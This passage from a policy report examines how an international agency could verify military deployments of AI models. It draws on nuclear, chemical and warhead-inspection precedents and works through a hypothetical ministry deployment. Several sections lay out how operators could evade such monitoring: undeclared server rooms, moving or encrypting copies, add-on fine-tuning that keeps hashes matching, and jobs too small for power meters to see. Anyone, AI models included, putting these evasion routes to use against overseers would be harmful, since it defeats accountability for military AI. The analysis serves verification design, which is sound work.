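| Scoring unusual answers (*API-TAIL*) | Weights and 200 answers | Median 99% detection when 10% of answers come from another model; at most 6.9% false alarms | The same |
| One-word answers (*Forty Questions*) | Earlier answers from the known model | 92 of 96 services matched their claim | Little, because the answers fit on one page |
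| Chip readings (Rahman and Tajdari) | Readings that the operator cannot alter | 98.2% accuracy; 3.06% false alarms | Live readings |
| Power probe, trained classifier (Gargiulo and Kulp) | Physical access to the power cable | 97% accuracy over three categories of work | Live readings; the probe still works on site |
| Power probe, declared work only (Kimpson) | Physical access and witnessed recordings | All 188 hidden training periods found; one false alarm in 8.8 hours | The same |
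| Hardware attestation (*Attestable Audits*) | Suitable chips, approved hashes and trust in the manufacturer | Working prototype; no detection rate | Live contact with the machine and the manufacturer's certificate service |

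## Inspection of military sites in law and practice

Every method in that table needs some cooperation from the operator, and no law now requires a military to cooperate with an inspection of an AI model. Governments have at times accepted such a requirement for uranium, chemicals and warheads. How well those arrangements worked depended largely on the physical features of what was being inspected, and a file of model weights has few such features.

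### Military exclusions in AI law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed AI law in force. Article 2(3), reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's page *Article 2*, excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. The preamble, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, also excludes civilian systems that a military adopts, even without modifying them. A French army unit that ran an ordinary commercial model would therefore have no obligations under the Act for that use.

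The preamble to the EU AI Act gives two reasons for excluding military AI, which appear in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the drafters considered public international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. International law regulates how armies fight, whatever software they use, but it has no rule on inspecting a model.

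The limits of the exclusion are less clear. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* describes how hard it is to separate national security, which is excluded, from public security, which is not. A police force and an intelligence service could use the same model on the same suspects but have different duties.

The exclusion covers AI "systems", which are products such as a chatbot or a targeting tool. Another paragraph of the same article, as reproduced on INNOQ's *Article 2*, applies the Act to any company that puts a general-purpose AI "model" on the European market, wherever the company is based. These developers must keep technical documentation. Developers of the most capable models must also test them for serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. The European Commission's AI Office can ask for the records and evaluate the model. A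 European regulator could therefore probably question OpenAI about how it trained a model that it sells in Europe, even if a copy of that model runs on a Pentagon network.

The regulator probably cannot examine Claude Gov itself, because Anthropic supplies it only to American national security customers and so does not put it on the European market. The regulator could still examine whatever training Claude Gov shares with the public Claude, which may be most of its training. This would reveal nothing about the classified copy, such as who runs it or whether anyone has fine-tuned it.

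The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, a country need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Defence matters are excluded entirely and "do not fall within the scope of the Convention", as the European Commission (2025) put it in a proposal on the treaty. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a legal commentary published by Opinio Juris, describes the national security clause as a "blanket exemption" that covers private companies as well as governments. Even without these clauses, the convention would be of little help to an inspector, because it leaves oversight to a body in each country and provides for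 no international inspections.

### Proposals for an international agency

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the leaders of OpenAI, wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, and they argued that tracking computing and energy use could make this practical. "Any project" would presumably include a military one, but they did not discuss what an inspector would do at a classified site.

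Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues took the opposite approach in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an organization that would certify countries instead of companies, by checking whether each country's regulators met an international standard. Members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries. This trade ban suits civilian AI because it hurts companies that export, but it would do little to a military that keeps its model to itself. The proposal is partly modeled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which works under a treaty that excludes military aircraft. States have followed aviation rules on those terms for about eighty years, which is the best argument for leaving militaries out.

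The opposite argument is that a military exemption would defeat the purpose of an agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computing power used for training and track chips to verify the cap. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence. If the treaty exempted military sites, a government could do its forbidden training there. The draft concerns training, so it would be less relevant to what a finished model does on a classified network.

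The common objection is that states would refuse. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because Soviet leaders would have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. The Pentagon's rules on foreign access and Trump's June memorandum suggest that Washington would be at least as reluctant now, and nothing in the Chinese procurement records suggests that Beijing would be more willing.

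Governments that said they would never admit foreign inspectors have sometimes done so. Soviet and American officers began inspecting each other's missile sites in the 1980s, about forty years after the Baruch Plan failed. The objection that governments will refuse inspection is strong when an agency asks for general access to classified networks, but weaker when it asks a narrow question that the host can answer without revealing much.

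### Paragraph 14 and nuclear submarines

The IAEA is the usual model for an AI agency, but it does not inspect most military nuclear work. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all nuclear material in peaceful activities. The five countries the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers do not have to. The United States lets the IAEA into some civilian plants under a voluntary-offer agreement that excludes activities of direct national security significance. An AI agency built on the same terms could not inspect the American networks where most of the known classified models run.

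The standard inspection agreement for other countries is a 1972 document called INFCIRC/153. It rests on accounting. A country records how much uranium and plutonium enters and leaves each part of its nuclear industry, inspectors measure independently, and the IAEA reports how much material it cannot account for. Paragraph 14 lets a country take material out of this system for a military use that is not a bomb, and submarine reactors are the main example. The text, in a copy hosted by FAS (the Federation of American Scientists), has these conditions:

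- The country tells the IAEA about the activity and undertakes not to use the material for nuclear weapons in the meantime.
- It keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material, and of any exports.
- Normal inspection resumes when the material returns to peaceful use.
- The IAEA has to agree to the arrangement, but this concerns timing, procedures and reports. It may not involve "any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

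The drafters deliberately left out a proposed requirement that the IAEA's Board of Governors approve each arrangement. *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards* (Mayhew 2023) explains that they did not want a country to block a treaty-permitted use simply because it disliked that use, and that they wanted the IAEA to agree quickly.

No country has concluded such an arrangement in more than fifty years, though three were negotiating one in 2026. The positions in the table come from Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*, Correio Braziliense's *Brasil não pode abrir mão de submarino nuclear* (2026), and the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 13* (2025) and *Agenda item 11* (2026), both Australian statements to the IAEA board.

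| Country | Fuel | Talks with the IAEA | First submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Inside sealed reactors from its AUKUS partners, Britain and the United States | Consultations "remain ongoing" (June 2026) | From the early 2030s |
| Brazil | Uranium that Brazil can enrich itself | No deadline (March 2026) | Launch planned for 2037 |
| South Korea | Imported uranium enriched to at most 20% | First technical meeting on October 8, 2026; talks to continue through 2027 | Mid-2030s |

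The Brazilian talks show that military secrets are a hard question even for a country with nothing illegal to hide. Brazil is working with the IAEA and a joint Brazilian-Argentine inspection body on what the Australian Embassy in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(e)* calls "special procedures". IAEA officials would like Brazil to accept the additional protocol, an optional agreement that gives inspectors wider access. Admiral Alexandre Rabello de Faria, who runs the navy's nuclear programme, told BBC News Brasil that he opposes this because Brazil should not negotiate over anything that compromises its defence.

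The dispute over board approval has also resumed. At a board meeting in November 2026, China's ambassador said that the board and all member states should decide how the IAEA monitors South Korea's fuel, according to VOA's *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards*. The US State Department answered that the IAEA already has authority to negotiate. In September, Britain had called China's similar complaints about Australia politically motivated and denied that the AUKUS partners would bypass the board, according to FCDO's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*. Britain said the Australian arrangement "will come to the Board for appropriate action", which could mean a vote or only a discussion, so the statement does not settle the dispute.

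Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, thinks the whole provision is a mistake. In *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Rauf (2025) calls it a loophole that would cause a "loss of continuity of knowledge", meaning that after a period without inspection, nobody could be sure the material had stayed where it should be. The risk is larger for Australia's submarines than for South Korea's, because Australia's would use weapon-grade uranium. According to the IAEA (2022), Australia's answer is that its partners would deliver complete, welded reactors. Removing the fuel would be extremely difficult and would leave the submarine inoperable, and Australia would have no plant that could turn the fuel into bomb material.

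Iran is an example of a lasting loss of access. It declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and the Israeli attack began before inspectors could visit. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Relatório da AIEA revela preocupação com as instalações nucleares do Irã* (2026). Iran also says it needs its highly enriched uranium for nuclear-powered ships and submarines, the purpose paragraph 14 was written for.

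The accounting behind paragraph 14 could work because uranium cannot be copied. If a navy takes out a measured amount of fuel and later returns it, inspectors can measure what came back, allow for what the reactor consumed, and see whether any is missing. A country could similarly declare the number of copies of a model on its classified network and the hash of each. But it could make one more copy while the model was outside inspection, then return or delete every declared copy, and the accounts would still balance.

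Encrypting the weights and tying the key to particular machines would be a rough counterpart to sealing the reactor. This would protect against an extra copy better than the declaration would, but the owner of the classified network also controls the machines, whereas Australia would not have built its reactors.

### Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than the nuclear rules because it bans a whole class of weapon for every member. Under Article IX, any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, including military bases, and the host cannot refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections, and its executive council can stop one only if three-quarters of the council's members vote to do so within 12 hours.

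Managed access made this acceptable by letting the host hide secrets that have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Under the treaty's verification annex, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict sample analysis to whether a listed chemical or one of its breakdown products is present. It may also ask inspectors to enter only a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random. If the host keeps inspectors away from an object or room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the object or room has no connection with the suspected violation.

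No member is publicly known to have demanded a challenge inspection. Governments may have feared retaliation, or thought that a search that found nothing would clear a guilty country. The procedure has therefore never been tested against a host that was cheating, so it is weaker evidence than its text suggests.

Routine inspections have a much better record. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction of all of it by July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile. The inspectors worked at declared sites, where they could count and sample drums and shells. Routine inspections were weaker at dealing with undeclared material. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin in March 2017.

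Nerve agents leave breakdown products in soil and concrete that a laboratory can find long afterwards, so a cheating host gains little from delay. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before it must let them through the perimeter. An operator could delete an AI model and overwrite the disks in a fraction of that time, leaving no trace except entries in logs that the operator keeps.

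The list of permitted measures also suits AI poorly because it lets the host hide its computers, on the assumption that what mattered was in the tanks and pipes. An inspector of AI models would need at least some contact with the computer, so the host could not simply log it off. The principle of managed access is easier to apply to AI than the list is. A host could still cover screens and disconnect secret files if it had another way to answer the agreed question and gave cleared staff permission to speak.

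### Counting warheads under New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that came into force in February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. It allowed up to 18 inspections a year in each country. Each missile had its own identifying number, and the two governments exchanged full lists every six months and notified each other when a missile moved.

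The hardest thing to verify was the number of warheads on a missile, because the warheads sit under a nose cone and their design is among the most secret things either country owns. The inspectors did it like this:

1. On arrival at a base, the host told them how many warheads each missile there carried.
2. The inspectors chose one missile.
3. The host's crew opened the front of that missile out of the inspectors' sight and put covers over the warheads.
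4. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the total with the host's figure. If the host said that one of the objects was not a warhead, they could check it with a radiation detector.

The host did not know in advance which missile the inspectors would choose, so giving false figures for even a few missiles risked detection. The inspectors learned how many warheads the chosen missile carried but almost nothing about the warheads' design.

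The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Russia refused to resume inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The State Department then reported that it could no longer be sure of Russia's warhead numbers, though it did not think Russia had gone far over the limit. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Analysts can still count silos in satellite images, but the images don't show how many warheads are inside.

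The method worked because a warhead is a countable object that takes a factory to make, and it was attached to a missile in a known place. Model weights have none of these properties. One file can serve thousands of people or none, and a copy takes minutes to make. If an inspector chose a server at random and found one declared model on it, this would be good evidence about that server and some evidence about the others on the declared list, but no evidence about copies stored elsewhere, such as on a disk in a safe.

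The treaty's rule for bombers is more useful to someone negotiating an AI agreement than its rule for missiles, because it shows how governments can substitute something they can count for something they can't. A bomber can carry a dozen or more nuclear weapons, but in peacetime the weapons are usually in storage, so there was nothing on the aircraft to count. The two governments agreed to treat each bomber as carrying one warhead. Both knew the figure was false, but they accepted the error because each could verify the number of bombers.

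### Information barriers

An information barrier takes a secret measurement and shows the inspector only whether the object passed. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one in the Trilateral Initiative. The two governments had plutonium left over from dismantled weapons and considered putting it under IAEA inspection, but the shape and exact composition of the pieces were secret. The plan was to leave each piece in a closed container and measure the radiation coming through its wall.

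A computer inside the barrier would check a few agreed attributes: whether the container held plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons material, and whether the mass was above an agreed minimum. The inspector would see only a green or red light for each attribute, not the measurements. The partners built and demonstrated prototypes and drafted a model agreement. In 2002 they declared the work complete, but neither country ever used the system to put weapons plutonium under IAEA inspection.

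Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007 to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could take part in verifying their dismantlement. In an exercise in Norway in June 2009, they reversed roles. Norwegians played the hosts, an invented nuclear power called Torland, and the British played inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons. They used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium so that no one could learn a real secret by accident. The two countries also built an information barrier with a red and a green light. The exercises showed that inspectors could follow an object through a guarded site under managed access and test it at the end, but they did not involve a real warhead or hosts who were trying to cheat.

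Both projects ran into the problem that the host and the inspector must each trust the box. The host has to be certain that it does not leak secrets or contain a transmitter, and the inspector has to be certain that the host has not rigged it to show green. The host will not let the inspector take the box away for examination once it has measured a real secret. A common answer is to build several identical boxes and let the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home and dismantle.

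Of the inspection precedents, information barriers suit model weights best. Measuring plutonium's attributes does not prove that a container holds a real warhead component, because any large enough lump of the right plutonium would pass. A file's hash is far more specific. If a trusted device inside the classified network read the file, found that its hash matched the developer's and lit a green lamp, the inspector would know that the file was the declared model and would learn nothing else.

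The box, however, tests only what the host puts in front of it. In the nuclear exercises, seals and cameras linked the object under test to the weapon the hosts had declared at the start. An inspector of a model would need an equivalent link between the file in the box and the file the chips are using, which hardware attestation is meant to provide. The host would also have to declare any fine-tuned version beforehand. The agency would then have a hash that matched the declaration, but no developer to confirm what the file was.

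### Counting chips and buildings

Several researchers think this emphasis on weights is misplaced, because the machines that use them can be counted. Yonadav Shavit made the case in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, which only a few companies can make. Governments could register the chips when they leave the factory and inspect a sample of them later. In his scheme, each chip would also occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, so an inspector could check whether its owner had used it for forbidden training.

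Mauricio Baker compared this task with nuclear verification in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He concluded that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those arms inspectors had managed. The preparations include ways to check chips without exposing what they compute, and an initial, incomplete inspection system that governments could extend quickly.

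The comparison with earlier treaties supports the case for inspecting training. A large data centre is a known site, with a power supply and cooling equipment that satellites can see, and its chips cannot be copied as software can. An agency could count the chips in a military data centre by choosing racks at random while the host hid the screens, much as American officers counted covered warheads. The agency would not need to know what was running.

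The support is much weaker for a single deployment. One model can run on a single server, which could sit in a locked room and draw no more electricity than a few houses. Shavit's snapshots would also be difficult to take on a classified network, because the weights in memory might include changes learned from secret documents. Controls have already failed to contain some chips, and the PLA laboratory that asked for Nvidia's H100s evidently expected to find a supplier despite the export ban. Any register started now would have to account for millions of chips that manufacturers have already sold.

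Paragraph 14 would make more sense for chips than for weights. A government could declare how many chips of each type it was moving out of inspection and into classified use, without describing their task. The agency could count them on the way in and, years later, on the way out, so a missing chip would show up in the accounts. Until then, the declared total would limit how much computing the declared part of the classified network could do. The government would have to accept that rival states might learn this total, roughly as the United States and Russia did with their warheads while New START's inspections lasted.

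## What an agency could establish about one classified deployment

Suppose a commercial developer delivers a closed-weight model to a defence ministry, which installs it on an air-gapped network. The government has agreed to let an international agency verify compliance with rules on frontier AI, and the agency wants to find out what happened to this model. The numbers in this hypothetical case are close to those of real models and machines.

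The model is a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights. This common design uses only some of the weights for each token, in this case 50 billion. Kimi K2, which is about the same size, uses about 32 billion, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models.

At 8 bits, each weight takes one byte, so the file is about a terabyte. *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, gives consistent sizes for a later Kimi model, about 2 terabytes at 16 bits and 594 gigabytes at 4 bits. A portable drive that writes a gigabyte per second could copy the one-terabyte file in about 17 minutes.

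Eight Nvidia H200 chips have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold the file but with little left for running the model. vLLM's *moonshotai/Kimi-K2 Usage Guide* gives 16 chips as the smallest set-up for Kimi K2 at 8 bits, so the ministry needs two eight-chip servers for each running copy. It declares two such servers to the agency, along with 200 others of the same kind on the network, and states that none of the 200 has the model.

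### Six facts and three kinds of access

The agency wants to establish that the transfer happened, which version the ministry has, how many copies exist, whether anyone has fine-tuned the model, what people use it for and, eventually, whether the ministry has deleted it. How much of this it can establish depends on the access it gets.

With records alone, the agency reads the files of the developer and the cloud host and never enters the classified site. If the ministry runs its own servers, there is no cloud host, so the agency can read only the developer's files. With managed access, inspectors visit the declared buildings and examine the hardware while the ministry covers its screens and papers. With a sealed check, a device inside the network reads files or chips and releases only the answers both sides have agreed on. The table treats each kind of access separately and assumes that the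 device works and both sides trust it, which nobody has yet demonstrated on a classified network.

| Fact | Records of developer and host | Managed access | Sealed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Yes, from the delivery record | Yes, from the ministry's transfer approval | Yes, if the file is still there |
| Version | The version delivered | The version in the ministry's own records | The exact version of each file tested |
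| Copies | Those on the host's list | A limit on running copies, and a sample of servers | Those on machines the device can read |
| Fine-tuning | Only jobs that the host ran and recorded | Signs of training during a visit | Whether a tested file has changed |
| Use | What the contract allows | Which offices have access, and what authorized staff can explain | Counts of prompts by type |
| Deletion | A certificate from the host or ministry | Destruction of the copies presented | Absence from machines the device can read |

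### The handover

The developer can prove the transfer with ordinary business records: a contract, a delivery date, a signed receipt and the hash of the file. These may be commercially confidential, but the developer could probably show them to the agency without revealing anything analysts typed into the model. The ministry might still object, because some government agencies classify which model runs on a particular network.

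A receipt does not prove that anyone installed the model. The package could sit on a disk for months while officials decide whether to approve it, as GPT-4 waited for accreditation on Microsoft's top-secret cloud. Managed access would help, because it would let inspectors see the ministry's transfer approval and the two servers.

The handover is the last event in the model's history that the developer can observe for itself. Until then, the model is on machines the developer controls, and the developer's logs record each change. Afterwards, the ministry installs, copies and uses the file on its own side of the air gap, where it may also fine-tune the model and eventually delete it. Anthropic, for example, said under oath that it could not see how the Pentagon used Claude.

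The ministry may still choose to send the developer news, but none of it would identify the file on a server. An order for a new version leads to another handover and shows that the ministry still wants the developer's models, but the old version could stay on the network beside the new one.

A developer could continue to observe the deployment after the handover if its own cleared staff worked on the network, as OpenAI says its staff will. But those staff could tell the agency only what the government allowed, so the handover would still be the last event the agency could confirm without the ministry's permission.

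The agency should therefore establish as much as it can at the handover. It could keep a hash of the model in every format the developer delivers. It could also ask the ministry to declare the serial numbers of the machines that will hold the weights. The developer could supply the conversion program in advance, so that if the ministry later converted the model to another format, a sealed device could repeat the conversion and check that the result matched.

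A stronger arrangement would encrypt the weights so that only registered chips could decrypt them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that security features built into chips might keep a frontier model contained this way and make all its uses known. It also lists unsolved problems, including how to trust the chips' suppliers. The ministry would object because whoever controls the key can switch off the model. It might agree to hold the key itself, in a device that recorded how many chips had received it.

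Open-weight models are deployed without a handover. Mistral lists its current large model, Mistral Large 4, as open-weight, so the company could observe nothing with certainty after publishing the file. The agency would first learn of a deployment from the ministry's declaration, a tender or an informant.

### Counting the copies

Inspectors can calculate the maximum number of running copies by counting chips. The 200 other servers have 1,600 chips, enough for 100 copies at 16 chips each. But according to Discoverer's figures, a model of this size needs only about 640 gigabytes of memory at 4-bit precision. It would then fit on one server, which doubles the maximum to 200 copies. Neither maximum includes stored copies, which need no chips.

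Suppose that four of the 200 servers secretly run the model, enough for two copies at 8 bits. The inspectors choose 20 servers at random and examine them well enough to recognize the model if it is there. They miss it only if all four of those servers are among the 180 that they leave alone. The chance of that for one of the four is 180/200. If that server escapes, 179 of the remaining 199 places are safe for the next one, and so on:

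(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) ≈ 0.654

The chance of finding at least one is therefore 1 − 0.654, or about 35%. For a sample of *n* servers, the numerators become 200 − *n*, 199 − *n*, 198 − *n* and 197 − *n*. To reach a 90% chance of detection, the product has to fall to 0.1 or below. Sampling 86 servers gives 89.7% and sampling 87 gives just over 90%, so the inspectors need to sample 87.

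The same calculation gives these results for other numbers of servers:

| Servers secretly running the model, out of 200 | Chance of detection with 20 inspections | Inspections needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 137 |
| 4 | 35% | 87 |
| 10 | 66% | 41 |

This method is standard for small groups of items, and the North American Plant Protection Organization's manual *Risk Based Sampling* has a section on using it for consignments of plants. It works badly for AI models because a violation involving very few machines can matter. One extra copy on two servers could serve an entire office, and the inspectors would have to examine more than two-thirds of the ministry's machines to have a good chance of finding it.

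Detection also depends on the test inspectors use at each server. Gao and colleagues' comparison of answers caught a typical altered model about 77% of the time. If the inspectors' test recognized the hidden model at that rate, their chance of finding it with 20 servers would fall from 35% to 28%. Repeated visits would raise that chance. If the test never missed, six separate random samples of 20 would find at least one of the four servers 92% of the time. That figure assumes the ministry left the copies in place between visits, but it could move them in an afternoon.

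A sealed device on each declared server would remove the need to sample. Reading a one-terabyte file and computing its hash should take minutes, so the devices could regularly check the files on all 200 servers and report only whether they had found an undeclared copy. The ministry could still hide the model from a simple search by compressing or encrypting the file, so it would be better for the devices to examine what the chips load when they start work.

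Sampling doesn't help if the ministry has another server room that it did not declare. The 35% and 90% figures assume that the inspectors are choosing from a list that includes the four servers. If the four are in an undeclared room, the inspectors could examine all 200 declared machines and find nothing. The figures give only the chance of catching a lie about the servers the ministry declared.

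Nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the IAEA has to verify that a country's declarations are both correct and complete, and measuring samples mainly tests whether they are correct. Baker and colleagues similarly divide AI verification into checking declared computing and searching for undeclared computing. Their proposals are for projects that use thousands of chips for months, which are much easier to find than a single classified deployment.

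The ministry's hidden room would need 16 chips to run one copy of the model. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, a small purchase for a defence ministry. They propose looking for unregistered chips through supply-chain records, intelligence, power monitoring and challenge inspections. These methods might find the room, but unlike with inspections of the declared servers, nobody can reliably estimate their chance of success.

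### The cost of fine-tuning

Many proposals for regulating AI set limits on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which help companies comply with the AI Act, include a rough formula for a language model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. Reading each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward to find how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

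The Commission gives the formula for dense models, which use all their weights for every token. For the ministry's model, *P* should be the 50 billion weights it uses per token. DeepSeek's V3, also a mixture-of-experts model, is a good check on this. It uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of about 4 × 10^24 for R1, which DeepSeek built from V3.

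Suppose the ministry fine-tunes its model on a billion tokens, about as much text as several thousand novels. This takes 6 × 50 billion × 1 billion, or 3 × 10^20, operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, about 330,000 times as many.

Sixteen chips would finish this job within about a day. The European Commission also gives a formula for calculating the number of operations from the hardware, which multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. In its example, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves 50% of it. The H200 has the same peak speed, so the ministry's 16 chips would need about 38,000 seconds, or ten and a half hours.

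The assumption of 50% of peak speed may be optimistic. DeepSeek used 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, which implies about a third of peak speed. At that rate the ministry's job would take 16 hours. At a fifth of peak speed, which is plausible for a team with little practice, it would take 26 hours. Nvidia's newer chips are considerably faster, so a day is a cautious estimate.

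The next table shows how long the same 16 chips, running at 50% of peak speed, would need to reach several legal thresholds. The first three thresholds come from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which counts fine-tuning as training.

| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of the ministry's job | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 33 | 15 days |
| Ban on further training of models that predate the treaty | 10^23 | 330 | 5 months |
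| Ban on any training run | 10^24 | 3,300 | 4 years |
| California's definition of a frontier model | 10^26 | 330,000 | 400 years |

The ministry's job falls below all of them. Under the EU's rule of thumb, someone who changes a model counts as the provider of a new one if the change uses more than a third of the original model's training computation, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The job would fall far below that too, but the AI Act doesn't apply to the ministry anyway.

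These thresholds are reasonable for catching the training of more capable models, since a billion tokens of military text would not turn an ordinary model into a superintelligence. But the agency may want to know whether the ministry removed the model's refusals or taught it to plan strikes, either of which takes much less computation. The Chinese team behind ChatBIT used about 100,000 dialogue records, almost certainly fewer than a billion tokens.

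Memory limits the ministry more than speed does. To adjust every weight, a typical training program stores each weight, its latest correction and two running averages. At 16 bits per value, this data takes up about 8 terabytes, so the ministry would need eight of its servers. If it instead trained a small add-on file and left the original weights alone, two servers would be enough, and the job would take about a third fewer operations.

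The ministry could therefore fine-tune the model overnight on the same two servers it needs to run the model. It would not have to buy more chips or construct a building, and nobody outside would see a change.

### The power it would use

An eight-chip H200 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so the two servers would draw about 20, roughly as much as three electric cars charging at home. Over a full day, the fine-tuning job would use about 480 kilowatt-hours. The largest site in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by the research group Epoch AI, is the New Carlisle data centre in Indiana, which Anthropic and Amazon use. Its computing hardware can draw an estimated 1,037 megawatts, about 50,000 times as much as the two servers.

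Epoch AI finds large AI data centers using satellite images, planning documents and company statements. It includes sites of roughly 100 megawatts and above, and warns that smaller ones are harder to find. A 100-megawatt site would draw 5,000 times as much power as the ministry's two servers. An agency using the same methods would find where companies train frontier models but would miss a ministry adjusting one.

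A power meter on the ministry's own building would not help much either. The 202 declared servers could draw about 2 megawatts, so two of them account for 1% of the load, less than the normal variation as people come and go. Baker and colleagues similarly expect that small deployments could go undetected within the sensors' margins of error.

A probe on the power cable of each chip would do better, because Kimpson's monitor detected hidden training within seconds. But the probe has to be in place during the training. A one-week visit each year would overlap with a one-day job on a random date about 2% of the time, and the ministry knows when the inspectors are coming.

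*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes giving inspectors temporary access to a site's code so they can match power readings to tasks, then using those examples to train a classifier for other times and places. The paper says it is unclear whether such classifiers would work between states. It also notes that the secrets inspectors learn might be obsolete within a couple of years if AI develops quickly. That may reassure a company, but a defence ministry's training data could include the names of informants, which stay sensitive for decades.

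A sealed device that checks the files would avoid this problem because it works after the event. If the ministry had used an add-on, though, the original file's hash would still match, so the device would have to check every file the software loads. The agency could not learn from a mismatch what the ministry had trained the model to do. It would have to ask, and the ministry could answer truthfully that the training data are secret.

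### What people use it for

The agency can learn from the contract what the ministry agreed to. Under managed access, inspectors could also interview staff whom the government had authorized to speak and see which offices have terminals. A terminal in a targeting unit suggests that the unit uses the model for targeting, but its staff also write routine reports and might use the model for those.

A device inside the network could read the prompts, sort them into categories and release only the totals. The totals would give a fair picture of common uses, for example that 60% of prompts asked for summaries, but would be poor at revealing rare ones. Suppose analysts send 100,000 prompts a day, ten of which break a rule. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag about 1,009 prompts. On a day with no violations it would flag about 1,000, and chance would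 vary that figure by about 30 either way. The agency could not tell the two days apart, and it could not read the flagged prompts to check.

Baker and colleagues limit their methods to rules about measurable properties of models, data and code. These could in principle include a ban on fine-tuning with weapons data, since a device could examine the training files. The methods would not cover a requirement that an officer review each target before a strike, because the review happens after the model has answered and may leave no trace on the server. An agency could check that requirement only by interviewing officers and reading strike records, and a ministry would be very reluctant to let foreigners do either.

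A count of the chips would at least give the agency an upper limit on how much the ministry could use the model. That would help enforce a rule limiting mass surveillance, because reading millions of messages takes a lot of computing. It would do little to enforce a rule against using the model to choose targets, because a list of targets is short and takes little computing to write.

### Deletion

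When the ministry stops using the model, it can send the agency a certificate of deletion. The cloud host can confirm that it removed the copies it managed. Inspectors with managed access could watch staff destroy the disks from the two declared servers and any backups the ministry presented.

The agency could also test whether a declared disk still held the model, without having to read the disk. In a method called proof of secure erasure, the agency supplies enough random data to fill the disk, and the ministry later returns a hash of all that data combined with a number the agency chooses at the last moment. A disk full of random data has no room for a terabyte of weights. But the ministry would first have to move its other files elsewhere, and it could move the weights with them.

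If the developer had encrypted the weights before the handover, inspectors could watch the ministry destroy the key. This is the best option for an honest ministry because it also makes any forgotten encrypted copies unusable, but a dishonest ministry might already have saved a decrypted copy.

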